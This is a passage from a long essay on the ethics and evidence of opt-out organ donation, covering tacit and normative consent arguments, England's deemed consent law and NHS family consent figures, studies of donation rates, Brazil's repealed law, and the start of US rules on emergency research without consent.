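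Gill's argument also leaves out people's wishes about being asked. In *From motivation to acceptability*, a Danish survey, 58.6 per cent of respondents disagreed with making everyone a potential donor automatically, and so did most of those who were willing to donate. Some of them may have worried about other people's silence rather than their own. But others may be like Pallikkathayil's colleague, who would happily lend you a book but wants you to ask first. In Enoch's terms, Gill's argument accounts for non-alienation but not sovereignty.

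### Silence as an act of consent

Saunders argues that consent is an act, and that people can consent by staying silent, as board members do when they don't object to the chairman moving their meeting. On his view, if the government has made clear that silence will count as consent, and objecting is not unreasonably burdensome, then people who do not opt out have actually consented, whether or not they wanted to donate. His argument is meant to avoid guesses about what people want.

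Saunders had been more doubtful in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation* (2010), where he wrote that failing to opt out is not a sure sign of consent, because people may not know the rule or understand what donation involves. He also thought that refusing might be a burden, since objectors could face social stigma unless the state kept their decisions private, and even making the decision forces people to think about their own death.

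According to MacKay, Saunders later claimed that most existing opt-out systems meet the conditions for tacit consent. MacKay thinks the evidence is against this. In a Eurobarometer poll, only 28 per cent of Europeans knew their country's rules on organ donation and transplantation. Among countries with opt-out laws, the figure was 19 per cent in Austria, 21 per cent in Spain and 33 per cent in France. Publicity does not always help much. After a huge advertising campaign for the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform, only 42 per cent of uninsured Americans knew that it offered financial help to people on low and moderate incomes.

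MacKay also thinks clear communication would not be enough, because people must understand that they are consenting. He imagines Peter, an Austrian who saw some government advertisements about the opt-out law but paid little attention and does not realise that he counts as a donor. After an accident leaves Peter brain-dead, doctors find no relatives and no record of his wishes, and they take his organs. They have broken no law, but MacKay finds it very implausible that Peter consented.

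Saunders appeals to the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay replies that this principle concerns whether somebody has broken the law, not whether they have agreed to something. Peter's case resembles that of the daydreaming board member, who in Edward's view had consented because he was responsible for listening. But following the meeting is part of a board member's job, and it is less obvious that citizens have a similar duty to study government advertisements.

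De Wispelaere, in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation* (2011), proposes a weaker requirement. An act can count as consent even if the person does not want what she is agreeing to, but the procedure should be "minimally approval-tracking", meaning that there is a good enough chance, perhaps more than 50 per cent, that people who perform the act want the result. In the example of 1,000 people, 760 would stay silent under the opt-out system and 700 of them would be willing, so silence would match people's wishes 92 per cent of the time. If only 20 per cent of the unwilling opted out, the figure would be 74 per cent. Both figures easily pass De Wispelaere's test. But he also suggests comparing procedures, and opting in does better on that test because everyone who registers in the example is willing. Under either test, somebody has to find out what silent people want, which Saunders hoped to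 avoid.

In *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, Saunders accepts that some governments have not done enough to inform the public, but he sees this as a fault in how they introduced the law. A government could write to everyone to explain that silence will count as consent to donation, and enclose a form for objecting. It could provide the letter in several languages and in braille, and ask community leaders to help reach groups that distrust the state or the medical system.

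Such letters would make the argument apply to many more people, though some would throw them away unopened. Refusing must also be easy. In *I am in favour of organ donation*, an analysis of comments by English health service staff, some respondents worried that homeless, elderly or vulnerable people, or people who are not good with technology, would struggle to record an objection. Saunders's defence works best for people who knew the rule and could easily have objected, and it does not justify taking organs from anybody else.

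### A duty to say yes

Saunders's 2010 paper contains a defence that could also cover people who have never heard of the law. It borrows Estlund's idea of normative consent, which holds that a refusal may have no effect if it would be wrong to refuse. For example, Estlund thinks that if your room-mate never lets you play your radio, you may sometimes play it anyway.

Saunders then argues that most people would be wrong to refuse to donate. He starts from Peter Singer's principle that we should prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Donated organs save lives, and most people lose little or nothing by giving them up after death. People may also owe something to fellow citizens, and to a health system that has treated them. He concludes that they have a duty to agree, and that if they stay silent, surgeons may treat them as if they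 had agreed. Saunders compares this with inheritance. If people generally have a duty to provide for their relatives, the law can pass an estate to the next of kin unless the dead person left a will saying otherwise.

The argument still allows people to opt out. Someone whose religion teaches that the body must be buried whole has a strong reason to refuse, so she has no duty to donate. Saunders is less sympathetic to people who are merely squeamish, and compares them to someone who lets a child drown to keep his clothes dry. Yet he thinks surgeons must respect their refusal too, because people's rights over their bodies include the right to make wrong decisions about them.

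In *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation*, Potts, Verheijde and colleagues object that Singer's principle makes donating a duty in almost all circumstances if it is the only way to prevent someone's death. They conclude that Saunders should have argued for compulsory donation, and they call his policy totalitarian. They also claim that donors are not dead when surgeons remove their organs, so nobody has a duty to agree to donate. That claim is controversial and, if true, would also be a serious problem for donation under opt-in laws.

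In his reply, *Normative consent and organ donation* (2011), Saunders insists that an explicit refusal can still be binding. Manson also thinks the charge of totalitarianism is misplaced. He imagines a dictator who orders everyone to cut down their trees for the state but lets anyone refuse.

Manson's own objection is that the argument can be read in two ways, and neither supports Saunders's conclusion. On the conservative reading, surgeons still need consent, and people have a duty to give it. But having a duty to give permission is not the same as giving it. It may be wrong of you not to let a poor person take some possessions you hardly use, but he still isn't entitled to take them without your permission. On the other reading, the duty is so strong that consent no longer matters. It is then hard to see why people may refuse, and Manson says we end up with an obligation to consent "unless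 we don't want to".

On the radical reading, surgeons may use a dead person's organs without consent unless she objected. This view is coherent, but it leaves almost no role for consent, because only someone who had opted out and then changed her mind could give it. Manson still thinks the idea is important in some way, because our organs are useless to us after death and can save other people.

It is also unclear why a wrongful refusal should be binding when a wrongful silence is not. Saunders answers with Estlund's example of a couple, in which one partner may be wrong always to refuse sex, but the other must still respect the refusal. He admits that neither he nor Estlund can say exactly how this case differs from the radio case, although Estlund suggests that refusals are more often binding when they concern the body. But the example also counts against treating silence as consent, because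 if one partner stays silent about sex, the other cannot take that as permission on the grounds that saying no would have been wrong. If organs are like sex in this respect, the surgeon needs explicit consent, and if they are not, Saunders needs another explanation of why people can opt out for bad reasons.

### Organs that need no permission

The simplest defence is that surgeons don't need consent to take organs from the dead. Emson, in *It is immoral to require consent for cadaver organ donation*, argues that nobody has the right to decide what happens to their body after death, and stresses that a dead body inevitably decays. If he is right, requiring permission gives people control they have no right to, and other patients die as a result.

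*Organ Donation* (2006), a report by the US National Academies, calls policies of this kind routine removal. Their supporters may think that society has authority over dead bodies, or that individuals and families have an enforceable duty to provide organs. The policies usually let people opt out in some circumstances, so they can look much like presumed consent, but their justification is the community's claim to the organs rather than the individual's wishes. A poll about donors' wishes could therefore undermine the case for presumed consent but would be largely irrelevant to the case for routine removal.

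Many people believe they have a say over their bodies after death, just as they can leave their property to whomever they like. Anyone who denies this has to explain why the state should honour an objection at all. One possible explanation, which Saunders mentions without defending, is that the dead have weaker rights than the living, so surgeons must respect an objection but do not need explicit consent. Another possible explanation is that living people would be distressed to know that the state would ignore their wishes.

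Some potential donors strongly dislike the idea that the state can take organs without permission. *'If I donate my organs it's a gift'* examined what people planned to do under an opt-out law. A few who intended to register as donors anyway thought that presuming consent implied state ownership of the body after death. One respondent in the English health service survey was so angry at the idea that they left the donor register after many years. A government that relied on this defence would have to take these reactions into account, even though they do not show that the dead have rights. The same attitude helps explain the scandal at Alder Hey, an English hospital where staff had removed and kept organs without authorisation.

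### Making everybody choose

Some critics of opt-out laws think governments should instead require everyone to say whether they want to donate, perhaps when they file a tax return or apply for a driving licence. Under this policy, called mandated choice, surgeons can rely on an explicit answer instead of interpreting silence.

Mandated choice does well even by Gill's standard. Suppose that 90 per cent of the 1,000 people in the example answered truthfully, and surgeons removed no organs from the rest. If willing and unwilling people were equally likely to answer, mandated choice would lead to 70 missed donors and no wrongful removals, compared with 60 wrongful removals under the opt-out system. Opt-out is narrowly better if the two mistakes are equally bad, but mandated choice is better if a wrongful removal is even a fifth worse than a missed donation.

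The answers might be less reliable in practice. Saunders points out that people often tick boxes on websites without reading what they are agreeing to, and someone filling in a tax form may answer a question about organ donation just as carelessly. People also change their minds after answering. In his 2010 paper, he noted that it is hard to find a form that everyone has to fill in, since many people have neither a passport nor a driving licence. For the choice to be mandatory, the government would also have to punish people who did not answer.

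Saunders's main reply is that supporters of mandated choice make an unfair comparison. They imagine their own system with a large public education campaign and the opt-out system without one. If the government has to write to everybody to make mandated choice fair, it could send the same letter under an opt-out law. Someone who did not want to donate would return the same form in either case, but under the opt-out law a willing person would not have to return it.

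Supporters of mandated choice might answer that the threat of a fine makes people pay attention. Saunders responds that it would be unfair to fine people for ignoring a duty they had never heard of, so the government would have to inform them first. This is a good reply to the claim that only mandated choice can inform the public. But a returned form still has an advantage over silence, because it shows that somebody received and answered the question. If a letter goes to the wrong address under mandated choice, the government can send another, whereas under an opt-out system it can't tell the silence of someone who never received the letter from that of a willing donor.

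### Do defaults bypass people's reason?

MacKay and his co-author Robinson also prefer mandated choice because they think an opt-out rule influences people without giving them reasons. Many people stick with the default, so an opt-out system can make them donors without persuading them of anything. MacKay and Robinson think this intrudes on autonomy and is therefore wrong, although other considerations may outweigh the wrong.

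In *Autonomy by Default*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that defaults are everywhere and most are harmless. Your employer does not violate your autonomy by choosing whether the office printer uses one side of the paper or two. Some American states register eligible residents to vote unless they opt out, and Sunstein thinks this is better than making them apply. Defaults can even increase autonomy by leaving people free to think about things they care about more.

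But Sunstein accepts that some defaults are objectionable. If the American tax authority gave 1 per cent of everyone's after-tax income to a charity unless they opted out, many people would object because they think nobody should lose money in this way without explicitly agreeing to it. Sunstein suggests that if presumed consent to donation is wrong, it is similarly because people should not lose parts of their body, even at death, unless they have said yes. He does not commit to this view, but he thinks it explains much of the public opposition.

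Sunstein seems right that the objection cannot be to defaults in general, since an opt-in system has a default too. A person who never thinks about donation keeps her organs under an opt-in system and loses them under an opt-out system, and nobody has reasoned with her in either case. So the dispute is again about whether taking organs from a dead person is a loss that requires her explicit agreement. Emson would say that it is not, because the organs no longer belonged to her.

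A default might also be acceptable if it helped people do what they already wanted. *Nudging to donate organs* warns that a survey in which most people say they are willing to donate often can't show this. People's underlying preferences also matter, as does the reason the default changes their behaviour. An opt-out rule that helps a willing but forgetful person is easier to defend than one that works because an unwilling person cannot face the paperwork. Both would add a donor, so a rise in donations would not show which was happening.

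### Which defences need a forecast

Gill's defence depends on a forecast of people's wishes, because an opt-out system makes fewer mistakes than opt-in only if enough silent people are willing to donate. It also depends on an estimate of how many unwilling people will manage to object. If a reliable poll found that most silent people did not want to donate, the argument would support opt-in instead.

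That poll would not undermine Saunders's argument from tacit consent, since people can agree to things they do not want. The argument fails if people do not know that their silence counts as consent, or cannot easily object. De Wispelaere's version also needs a forecast, because it depends on whether silence matches people's wishes often enough.

Normative consent and the view that surgeons need no consent both depend on moral claims about duties to donate and rights over dead bodies, not on what silent people want. Surveys of people's wishes cannot confirm those claims. If a government relies on either argument, whether it is entitled to take the organs depends on whether the moral claims are true, regardless of whether it is right about the donors' wishes.

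## How opt-out donation laws work and what they changed

England has a soft opt-out law, which means families can still stop a donation. The *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* amended an older statute that lets surgeons remove organs only with "appropriate consent". Previously, that consent came from the person who had died or from a representative she had appointed. If she had made no decision and appointed nobody, a close relative or friend could decide. The 2019 Act put the dead person's own deemed consent ahead of the relative's decision. Relatives therefore lost the legal power to decide for an adult who had made no decision, but they can still give evidence about what she would have wanted.

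### From the hospital bed to the operating theatre

Only about one person in a hundred dies in circumstances that allow organ donation. Suppose a 45-year-old woman who has always lived in Leeds has a severe brain bleed. She could become a donor if doctors confirm her death by testing her brain while a ventilator keeps her organs going. She could also donate if they decide, after talking to her family, that further treatment is no longer in her interests, and her heart stops after they withdraw it. A specialist nurse then has to find out whether there is consent, following the steps in the Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023), the regulator's official guidance.

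The nurse first checks the NHS Organ Donor Register, where people can agree to donate all or some of their organs, refuse, or name a representative. Registration is optional, and telling a friend or relative also counts as a decision. If the woman registered a refusal, donation must not go ahead unless her family knows that she later changed her mind. If she registered a yes, she gave actual consent, and the nurse does not need to rely on the 2019 Act. If she named a representative, that person decides.

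If she left no decision, the nurse checks whether the Act covers her. It applies to adults who had ordinarily lived in England for at least 12 months before they died. Someone who moves to England on 17 January and dies on 15 January the next year misses the threshold by two days. The Act excludes children, as well as adults who for a long time before death could not have understood that their silence would count as consent. The Human Tissue Authority suggests treating 12 months as a long time. Prisoners are also exempt, because they do not live in prison voluntarily. If the nurse has reasonable doubts about where a patient lived, the nurse treats the patient as exempt and asks a relative to decide, as under the old law. Most of these exemptions make sense if silence is to count as consent, since they remove people who had little chance to learn the rule or to object.

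The law covers the woman from Leeds, so the nurse explains to her family that it treats her as having consented, and asks what they know about her views. Donation must stop if a relative or a friend of long standing provides information that "would lead a reasonable person to conclude" that she would not have agreed. A niece's evidence can count for as much as a husband's. The nurse considers how recent the information is, whether anybody else can confirm it, and how well the speaker knew the patient. Most importantly, the information must be about the patient's own view. It would probably be enough if her sister remembered her saying last year that she wanted to be buried whole, but the sister's own distress at the thought of the operation would not cancel the consent in law.

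The family might also say that she had never heard of the opt-out law. The Human Tissue Authority tells nurses that this alone does not stop her from counting as a donor. On that point England treats people much as Austria treated Peter, the man in MacKay's example who never realised that he counted as a donor. In England, though, doctors would not have taken Peter's organs, because they could not find any relatives. While considering the bill, Parliament received a commitment that donation would not proceed if there was no family to speak to. The statute contains no such rule, but the Authority advises hospitals to keep the commitment because it thinks the damage to public confidence from breaking it would outweigh the benefit of the organs.

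Even when the family is present and has no evidence of a refusal, consent makes donation lawful but not compulsory. The nurse and doctors make the final decision in conversation with the family. If relatives object, the nurse should try to understand their concerns and, where appropriate, overcome them. The statute gives families no veto, but they have one in practice because hospital staff are reluctant to operate against their wishes.

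### What families decide

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025), from the body that runs the donor register, gives the results of these conversations in England between April 2024 and March 2025:

| What the patient had decided | Conversations with families | Consent established |
|---|---|---|
| Opted in | 1,109 | 86.6% |
| No decision, deemed consent applied | 872 | 46.3% |
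| No decision, deemed consent did not apply | 264 | 38.3% |
| Opted out | 256 | 0% |
| All patients | 2,501 | 58.6% |

Even when the law treated silence as consent, donation lacked support in more than half of cases. Support was only eight percentage points higher than among exempt patients, a mixed group that includes children.

The most recent figures, which cover the whole United Kingdom, are slightly worse. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports 1,092 cases of deemed consent in 2025/26, and in 602 of them the family did not support donation. Another 167 families overruled a relative who had explicitly agreed to donate. Across all cases the consent rate was 57 per cent, down from 69 per cent five years earlier.

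The explanatory notes to the *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* put support for donation at around 80 per cent. By March 2025, about 40 per cent of England's population had opted in and 4 per cent had opted out. If 80 per cent were willing to donate, including everyone who had opted in, about 72 per cent of those who had recorded no decision would be willing, but families agreed in only 46 per cent of cases. These figures may not be a reliable test of the law's assumption about people who stay silent.

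That gap has at least two possible explanations. Families may be refusing on behalf of many people who would have said yes, or the polls may overstate how willing people are to donate. The NHS figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because they record what families decided and not what the dead person wanted. The calculation is also rough, since the population figures include children, and the people who die in intensive care are not representative of the country.

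The figures show that a presumption based on the national average suits some communities much better than others. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* (2023) covers 20,151 conversations in England between 2015 and 2023. Families consented in 68 per cent of the conversations about Christian patients and 14 per cent of those about Muslim patients. The rate was 69 per cent for white patients and 33 per cent for black patients. Some of these family decisions may reflect distrust of hospitals more than the patients' own views. But a nurse who assumed that a Muslim patient with no stated wishes had a four in five chance of being willing to donate would be relying on a poll of mostly non-Muslim people.

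The way staff raise the subject also seems to affect whether families consent. When no specialist nurse took part, 32 per cent of conversations led to consent, compared with 69 per cent when the nurse and the medical team approached the family together. Some of that difference may arise because doctors do not wait for a nurse when a family has already made its refusal clear.

### Transplants that nobody had in mind

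Deemed consent covers kidneys, livers, hearts, lungs, corneas, bone and skin, but some transplants still require explicit permission. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government Response to the Consultation on the draft Human Tissue* (2020) lists these as transplants of a face, an arm, a leg, a brain, a spinal cord or any part of the reproductive system. A windpipe also requires explicit permission, unless surgeons transplant it together with a heart and lungs. Most of the listed transplants were not yet possible when the government drew up the list.

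Whether deemed consent covers a tissue can depend on what surgeons want it for. It covers taking an artery for a liver transplant, but not taking one as part of a leg transplant. Surgeons can also rely on it to transplant liver cells directly, but not to supply the cells to a company to make into a medicine. Deemed consent never covers research, even on organs that surgeons removed lawfully and then could not use.

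The department's main reason was that people would not expect the law to cover such things. Someone who saw the publicity and stayed silent may well have been thinking of her kidneys, but she is much less likely to have considered whether surgeons could give her face to a stranger. This is a good reason whether we treat silence as tacit consent or as evidence of willingness. People can tacitly consent only to what they understood they were being asked. The evidence of willingness comes from polls about organ donation in general, which are a poor guide to what people think about giving away a hand. Emson, who thinks the dead have no say over their bodies, would have no such reason to treat a face differently from a kidney.

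The department also gave two narrower reasons. First, the law was meant to help people waiting for routine transplants, and Parliament had received assurances that it would not extend beyond that. Second, the department doubted that donors who had stayed silent would have understood what they were giving, because drug companies might profit from medicines made with donated cells.

Some people who responded to the government's consultation thought nothing should be exempt, arguing that a law without exceptions would be easier to understand, help more patients and supply organs for pioneering surgery. For whole organs and limbs, this was a minority view. Of 3,279 respondents, 54 per cent accepted the proposed list and 16 per cent said that nothing on it should be exempt. But 51 per cent wanted no exemption for tissues such as skin and bone when surgeons needed them for a novel transplant, and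 61 per cent wanted none for cells used in medicines. The department kept both exemptions anyway. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom the government had contacted because they had answered its earlier consultation, so they may not have been typical. Still, if majority approval were enough to justify acting on silence, these results would have been a reason to extend the law to those tissues and cells.

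Williams, O'Donovan and Wilkinson (2022), in *Presumed dissent?*, point out that exempting certain body parts from an opt-out law is also a presumption, since it treats people who stay silent as unwilling to donate those parts. They found very little discussion of how to justify this, and they propose judging exemptions by the goals of the opt-out laws. One goal, which all four UK governments stated, was to increase the supply of organs. The exemptions seem to hinder that goal, but only slightly so far, because UK surgeons carried out only six limb transplants between 2012 and the government's response in 2020, and the exemptions do not ban such operations.

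The exemptions are harder to judge by Gill's standard of making the fewest mistakes, because hardly anyone knows what the majority would prefer. If most people would be happy to donate a hand, the government would have to drop the exemption to meet that standard. But a mistaken presumption of dissent is easier to correct, since the nurse can still ask for permission.

As Williams and colleagues note, a relative will usually answer, because few people leave instructions about such things. A widower may know no more than the surgeon about what his wife thought of face transplants. Returning to explicit consent therefore gives the decision to someone who knew the patient and will have to live with it, and it avoids surprising the public, but it does not give the patient a say she would otherwise have lacked.

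Surprise explains only part of the list. Of the 71 respondents who suggested a further exemption, 51 named the eyes. Some linked the eyes to a person's identity, and others mentioned religious beliefs that people need their eyes to see God in the afterlife. The department refused because corneal transplants are common, with about 4,500 in 2018, and because anyone who objects can say so on the register. Yet it exempted reproductive tissue, even for routine transplants, to reassure people. It therefore let public sensitivity outweigh how common an operation is for reproductive tissue, but not for eyes. If the aim is to avoid taking what people who never recorded a choice would have refused, the government needs to know how many of them object in both cases.

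The rule for changing the list is more consistent. Before bringing a transplant under deemed consent, the department would have to consider whether the public accepts the procedure and whether patients need it, consult on the change, and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Surgeons becoming good at the procedure is not enough. The department would then publish a statement explaining the change. People's silence about the old list therefore does not automatically become consent to a procedure invented later. The same precaution could apply to options an AI devises.

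### Did opt-out laws produce more donors?

Part of the enthusiasm for opt-out laws comes from a 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which compared 11 European countries. In the seven opt-out countries, an average of 98 per cent of people counted as consenting, because so few had opted out. In the four opt-in countries, the average was about 15 per cent. But these figures measure legal consent among living people. To become a donor, a person also has to die in the right circumstances, in a hospital with the staff and equipment to arrange a transplant, and in most countries her family has to agree.

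Williams and colleagues describe a 2008 review for the UK's Organ Donation Taskforce, which found five studies of the switch to opt-out in Austria, Belgium and Singapore. Donation rose after the change in all of them. But the taskforce noted that countries had also improved their infrastructure or spent more on transplant programmes, so the rise may not be due to the law alone. Comparisons between opt-out and opt-in countries have a similar problem, because the countries also differ in road deaths, health spending and religion.

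In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both problems by following countries over time and allowing for existing trends. They identified 39 opt-out countries but could use only five: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Most of the others had changed their law before reliable records began, and in some, doctors had presumed consent before the law allowed it.

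For each of the five countries, the researchers collected the number of deceased donors per year up to 2022. They modelled each country's starting level and trend, the effect of the pandemic, and any change in donation once an opt-out law was in force. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 per cent a year regardless of the law. The switch to opt-out was associated with a fall of 1.7 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 6.6 per cent to a rise of 3.5 per cent, so the law may have had no effect. The data were about 160 times as probable under a model with no effect of the law as under one that included it. The researchers also found no sign that donation began to grow faster after the switch, as it might have if the law needed time to work.

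The five-country result is good evidence against a large average effect. It is weaker evidence about any particular country, because the model estimates a single effect for all five, and a gain in one could cancel out a loss in another. Wales may be an example of a gain, since Williams and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Jane Noyes and others in which the Welsh consent rate rose from 45.8 to 61.0 per cent between 2015 and 2017. This is consistent with the five-country result, because a higher consent rate may not bring a matching rise in donors if fewer patients die in circumstances that allow donation. The Welsh rate also varies a good deal because the numbers are small. In 2024/25 it was 57.2 per cent, slightly below England's, based on only 138 conversations.

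England's consent rate was lower than expected after the law took effect. NHS Blood and Transplant had projected from past trends that the rate would reach 73 per cent without a change in the law, and hoped that the law would raise it to 78. The planned evaluation began after the system had had two years to settle. Across the next 1,161 conversations, the consent rate was 61 per cent. After adjustment for the patients' religion, ethnicity, prior decisions and other factors, the odds of consent were 29 per cent lower under the new law than before it.

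They did not conclude that the law caused the fall in consent. It came into force on 20 May 2020, during the first coronavirus lockdown, and they accept that it may never be possible to separate its effect from the pandemic's. The consent rate was 69 per cent in the first year and fell only afterwards. The Organ Donation Joint Working Group's *A Bolder, Braver Approach for Organ Donation in the UK* (2026) quotes a conclusion from 2024 that the law was "very unlikely" to have caused the decline. It points instead to falling public support for the NHS, and to similar falls in charitable giving and volunteering. But the group, which brings together the NHS and the UK's governments, also thinks deemed consent confuses the public and can discourage willing people from registering.

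The government had hoped opt-out would lead to 700 more transplants a year, but the number of deceased donors has risen only slightly in recent years. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026), the UK had 1,397 deceased donors in 2021/22 and 1,429 in 2025/26. Over the same period, the number of patients waiting for a transplant grew from 6,260 to 8,280.

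An opt-out law could even reduce the supply of organs if it discourages living people from giving a kidney to someone they know. Dallacker and colleagues describe two international comparisons that suggest this. One found that opt-out laws might increase donation after death but reduce living donation. The other, covering the wealthy countries of the OECD, found no significant difference in deceased donors but significantly fewer living donors in opt-out countries. Perhaps relatives feel less pressure to volunteer if they think the law has solved the shortage. But these comparisons between countries have the weaknesses already described. The number of living donors in the UK has hardly changed, from 940 in 2021/22 to 953 in 2025/26, although those figures start too late to show what happened when England changed its law.

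### What silence tells the family

The results may be mixed because researchers have grouped very different laws together. In *Opt In?*, Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026) separated strict opt-out laws from weak ones and compared donation before and after each change in the law, using data on 94 countries. A family that wants to prevent donation may have to go to court under a strict law but can refuse with little or no difficulty under a weak one. Donation rose after countries adopted strict laws, but barely changed, and in some cases fell, after they adopted weak ones.

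Chan and colleagues explain this by modeling donation as a game between a potential donor and her family. The donor moves first and can accept the default or take the trouble to change it. Her family then decides whether to allow donation, having seen what she did but without knowing what she wanted. Their decision depends on how willing they think she was, how distressing they find the idea, and how hard the law makes it to refuse.

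Registering as a donor in an opt-in system takes some effort, so a family that finds its mother's name on the register has good reason to think she meant it. In an opt-out system, a willing person doesn't have to do anything, so her record looks the same as that of someone who was unwilling but never filled in the form. Her family therefore learns less from her silence than it would have from a registration.

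A hypothetical example shows how this can reduce donations. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 are willing to donate and 40 are not. Because changing the default takes effort, only two thirds of the willing would opt in under an opt-in law, and only half of the unwilling would opt out under an opt-out law. Suppose also that families agree to donation only if they are at least 80 per cent sure their relative wanted it.

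| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| People who change the default | 40 willing | 20 unwilling |
| People who stay silent | 20 willing, 40 unwilling | 60 willing, 20 unwilling |
| Chance that a silent person was willing | 33% | 75% |
| Donors if families can refuse | 40 | 0 |
| Donors if families cannot refuse | 40 | 80 |

Silence is better evidence of willingness under the opt-out law than under opt-in, but it is still not enough for these families, so they refuse. All 60 willing donors are lost, including the 40 who would have registered under opt-in. If families cannot refuse, the opt-out law produces 80 donors, twice as many as opt-in, but 20 of them did not want to donate.

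These results depend on the assumptions. If families needed to be only 70 per cent sure, they would accept silence under the opt-out law, which would then produce 80 donors even with a veto. If departing from the default took no effort, everyone willing would opt in under one system and everyone unwilling would opt out under the other, so both would produce 60 donors. Chan and colleagues tested their model's predictions in a large laboratory experiment, where participants decided whether to register and whether to consent on someone else's behalf. Opt-in did at least as well as opt-out unless registering was costly and the family had very little power to refuse.

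Neither the experiment nor the international data is conclusive, because people in a laboratory are not grieving and a government that adopts a strict law may also invest heavily in transplants. But the theory fits what happens in British hospitals. Families in England supported donation in 87 per cent of cases if the patient had opted in and in 46 per cent if she had said nothing. The UK's opt-out laws still let people register a yes, which is a stronger signal than silence. Families may therefore take silence as a sign of reluctance, since a keen donor could have registered. NHS Blood and Transplant now seems to accept that silence is not enough. In August 2026, six years after England began treating silence as consent, the organisation started a campaign for another million people to say yes explicitly.

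Mandated choice would remove the ambiguity, but Chan and colleagues cite research by Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth suggesting that asking people to choose registers no more donors than an ordinary opt-in system.

A stricter law takes away families' power to refuse, so they no longer need to be convinced. Austria and Singapore have such laws, though Chan and colleagues report that countries now rarely, if ever, enforce an opt-out law strictly. The gains in their study therefore come from a policy that few governments seem willing to carry out. A strict law also excludes the family from the decision, even though they are the people most likely to know that a patient who registered no objection would have refused.

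### Brazil's repeal, and the laws that lasted

A law passed in Brazil in 1997 made adults donors unless their identity card or driving licence recorded a refusal, and it allowed doctors to remove organs without asking relatives. Many Brazilians did not trust the hospitals that would apply it, and some feared that doctors would declare patients dead too early to get their organs. People who had never thought about donation went to have their refusal recorded. Medical organisations also opposed the law, and many doctors kept asking families. The government abolished presumed consent in 1998 and went back to requiring the family's authorisation.

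Brazil's law failed even though people could object and the rule was widely known, which are Saunders's conditions for tacit consent. Having to object alarmed people who distrusted the state. Refusing was also harder for poorer Brazilians without identity papers, because it meant going to an office to have a document stamped.

British opt-out laws can lose public trust too. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Donation and Transplant Group written update* (2025) records just over 52,000 opt-outs in one quarter, more than twice as many as in the same quarter a year earlier, and suggests that negative stories in the press and on social media were the likely cause. An opt-out is a loss to patients who need organs, but it lets someone who has stopped trusting the system protect herself at once, without waiting for a government to repeal it.

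The British laws have been politically secure so far. The Welsh assembly passed its law by 43 votes to 8 and the Scottish Parliament by 116 to 3, and in England nobody formally objected to the bill. Governments had addressed public concerns beforehand. England's first consultation on the change drew 17,047 responses, and ministers exempted face transplants and reproductive organs, the most alarming possibilities. They also promised that nurses would talk to families, to reassure people that surgeons wouldn't take a relative's organs before the family reached the hospital.

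Keeping those promises has meant giving up organs that the law would allow surgeons to take. The Human Tissue Authority tells hospitals not to proceed with a lawful donation if the risk to public confidence might outweigh the benefit. This restraint probably helps explain why England's law has survived and Brazil's did not, although the two countries' hospitals and politics are too different for the comparison to prove it. It also means that surgeons in England rarely take organs on the basis of silence alone. Before they operate on someone who never stated a wish, a nurse has nearly always spoken with people who knew the person and given them the chance to refuse.

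## The rules for emergency research without consent

A paramedic treating someone who is bleeding to death may have only a few minutes and no relative to ask for consent. If researchers could study only patients who had agreed beforehand, they could hardly test treatments for severe bleeding or cardiac arrest. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* (Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd, 2022) mentions a British intensive care trial in which only 2.6 per cent of participants were able to consent before being randomly assigned to a treatment.

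These patients still receive unproven treatments when they are left out of research. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) notes that doctors adopted much of standard emergency care without adequate trials. Trials later showed that some of these treatments were useless or harmful.

### How the American rule came about

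From about 1980, some American researchers enrolled emergency patients first and asked for consent afterwards. Federal regulators ended this practice in mid-1993, and much emergency research stopped with it. Congress held a hearing on the problem in May 1994. That October a coalition of medical and research organisations issued a consensus statement, and in January 1995 the FDA helped run a public forum. The agency published a draft rule in September 1995 and gave the public 45 days to comment. The final rule took effect on 1 November 1996.

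The FDA announced the final rule in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which responds in detail to the roughly 90 comments it received. Most were supportive, and many came from medical societies or industry groups. The 16 opposing comments came mainly from individuals. Some opponents mentioned Nazi Germany and the American radiation experiments on people who had not consented. Others complained that people who objected to such research had no way to opt out.

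The FDA replied with the principle of respect for persons from the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics. The principle requires honouring the choices of people who can choose and protecting people who can't. The agency added that doctors routinely treat unconscious patients without consent. That comparison is imperfect, because a doctor normally picks a treatment for the patient's sake, whereas a trial may assign it at random. The rule's protections have to make up for that difference. After reading comments on the draft, the FDA added two of the most important protections, the requirement for evidence from animal studies and the duty to ask relatives whether they object.

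### Getting a trial approved

Suppose several hospitals in an American city want to test a drug that may slow severe bleeding. Ambulance crews would give every patient the usual treatment and add either the drug or a placebo at random. Nobody knows yet that one of the patients will be Ruth, a 52-year-old cyclist. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that vets research on human subjects, must approve the trial. A licensed physician who has no part in the trial must also agree with the board's findings, so that the board does not rely on the researchers' medical opinion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets out what the board must find.

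Patients must be in a life-threatening situation, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial must be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective. These conditions prevent researchers from experimenting on people whom doctors already know how to save. "Unproven" includes standard treatments that nobody has tested properly. "Unsatisfactory" includes treatments that work but save too few people, act too slowly, or need refrigeration that ambulances lack.

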